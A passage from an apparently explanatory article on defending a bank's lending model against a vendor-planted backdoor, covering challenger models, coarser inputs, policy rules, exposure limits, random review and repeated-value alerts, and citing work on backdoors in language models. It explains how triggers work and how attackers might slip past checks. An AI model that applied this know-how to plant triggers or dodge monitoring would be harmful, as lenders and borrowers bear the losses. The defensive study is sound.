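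Better methods may relax some of these conditions, but without assumptions about the data, removing a backdoor through queries can't in general take much less work than training a new model. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a defender with clean data can always ignore the suspect model and train a new one. For a bank with enough loans of its own, this is a more practical protection than the theoretical methods.

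### A second model that can stop a loan

A bank that trains its own model can keep the vendor's and run both on every application. If their results differ sharply, the bank can hold the loan until a person has reviewed it. This makes the bank's challenger model a permanent control as well as a validation test.

Suppose the bank reviews an approval whenever its own model's estimate of default probability is at least 10 percentage points above the vendor's. If a trigger lowers the vendor's estimate to 2%, the loan avoids review only when the bank's estimate is below 12%. The bank's model would have approved that applicant anyway, so the accomplice gained nothing by using the trigger.

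The rule also makes reviewers spend time on harmless disagreements. If it stops 1,500 of 20,000 approvals a year and each review takes 20 minutes, the reviews take 500 hours. Raising the threshold to 15 percentage points would reduce the work and still catch a loan that the vendor's model scores at 2% and the bank's at 20%. A weak second model would miss more triggered loans, but the bank could also use it as a fallback if it had to suspend the vendor's model.

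### Coarser inputs, policy rules and limits

The bank can also remove detail from an application before the model receives it. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a tax authority whose fraud model has a backdoor triggered by how an address is written, such as "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street". If the authority converted every address to one standard form, the spelling could no longer trigger the backdoor.

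Rounding works in a similar way for numbers. If the bank rounds loan amounts to the nearest 500, the model receives 10,500 instead of 10,370, and the edited rule never applies. Rounding also reduces the number of inputs available for the cryptographic triggers described earlier. In the example with 16 million options, rounding the loan amount and income to the nearest thousand would leave about 16.

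Coarser inputs don't stop a trigger made of common values. A loan of 10,000 stays at 10,000 after rounding, and honest applicants who ask for 9,900 would match the trigger too. The bank should also use past loans to measure how much accuracy the model loses with coarser inputs, because the vendor trained it on exact values.

A policy rule outside the model applies whatever score the model gives. For example, the bank might refuse any unsecured loan above half of the applicant's annual income. In the table of applicants at the start, the trigger got B, C and D approved for 10,000. The rule would stop the loan to B, who earned 18,000, but not the loan to D, who earned 24,000 and also defaulted. It would also turn away some honest borrowers on low incomes. The bank has to run the rule on its own system, since an insider at the vendor could change a rule in the vendor's scoring code.

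Exposure limits cap a bank's losses without requiring it to identify the bad loans. If a backdoor trigger gets 40 loans of 10,000 approved, 400,000 is at risk. If the model can approve only loans of up to 5,000 without review, the same 40 people can borrow half as much, though the attacker could recruit more. The bank can therefore also limit the number of automatic approvals. If it allows 500 in the first three months after an update, it can lose at most 2.5 million in principal on them, even if all are fraudulent. For card payments, the bank can ask the cardholder to confirm anything above a set amount, regardless of the fraud score.

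### Reviewing a random sample of approvals

Random review has an advantage over targeted review, because an attacker can't avoid it by learning the bank's selection rules. Suppose accomplices take out 40 triggered loans a year and the bank reviews a random 5% of approvals. The chance of reviewing at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

The reviewer must still recognise a triggered loan. The sample would contain about two on average, along with about 998 ordinary loans if the bank approves 20,000 a year. The table shows how much the result depends on the reviewer.

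| Share of approvals reviewed | Chance of drawing at least one | Chance of recognising at least one, if reviewers recognise 30% | If they recognise 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 11% | 4% |
| 5% | 87% | 45% | 18% |
| 10% | 99% | 70% | 33% |

If reviewers check 5% of loans, helping them recognise 30% of the triggered loans they see, instead of 10%, catches more of those loans than doubling the sample. One way to improve recognition is to hide the model's score until the reviewer has made a decision, since a reviewer who sees a default probability of 2% may overlook a weak application. The reviewer can also ask for evidence that the lender doesn't normally check, such as a builder's quote when the loan is for home repairs.

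Two bad approvals that share the same values would be stronger evidence of a backdoor than one strange loan. At a 5% sampling rate, the chance of drawing two or more triggered loans in a year is about 60%. On average, the first triggered loan to be sampled is the 20th, and the accomplices have borrowed about 190,000 by then. If the bank reviews sampled loans before paying out, it can at least stop that one.

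### Alerts on repeated combinations

A computer can check every approval for repeated values, which a reviewer with a small sample can't do. In the training data, one in every 1,000 genuine loans had the home-repair combination. A lender with 20,000 loans a year would expect about 20 with that combination, give or take four or five. If 40 accomplices raise the count to 60, the excess is far too large to be due to chance.

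A lender with 200,000 loans would expect about 200, give or take 14. Forty more would be less than three times that variation, and a lender watching thousands of combinations could easily mistake it for chance.

An alert for applications that share certain values should send a loan to a reviewer rather than reject it, because honest people also borrow 10,000 for home repairs. The alert would probably miss a trigger like CatBack's, because the triggered applications don't need to have any values in common.

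Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that blocking known triggers one at a time also fails against an attacker who can generate new ones. The bank would have to learn the rule behind the triggers. Kaneko proves that when an attacker installs the rule only through the labels of poisoned records, a defender who knows the training method and has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn it equally well. The proof doesn't cover a rule that someone writes directly into the model file, and the experiments used language models.

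A bank would have difficulty getting the examples. The home-repair attacker needed 50 altered loans, so the bank might need about 50 confirmed cases, and many ordinary loans for comparison. If each case were a loan of 10,000, the accomplices would have borrowed 500,000 by the time the bank had enough cases.
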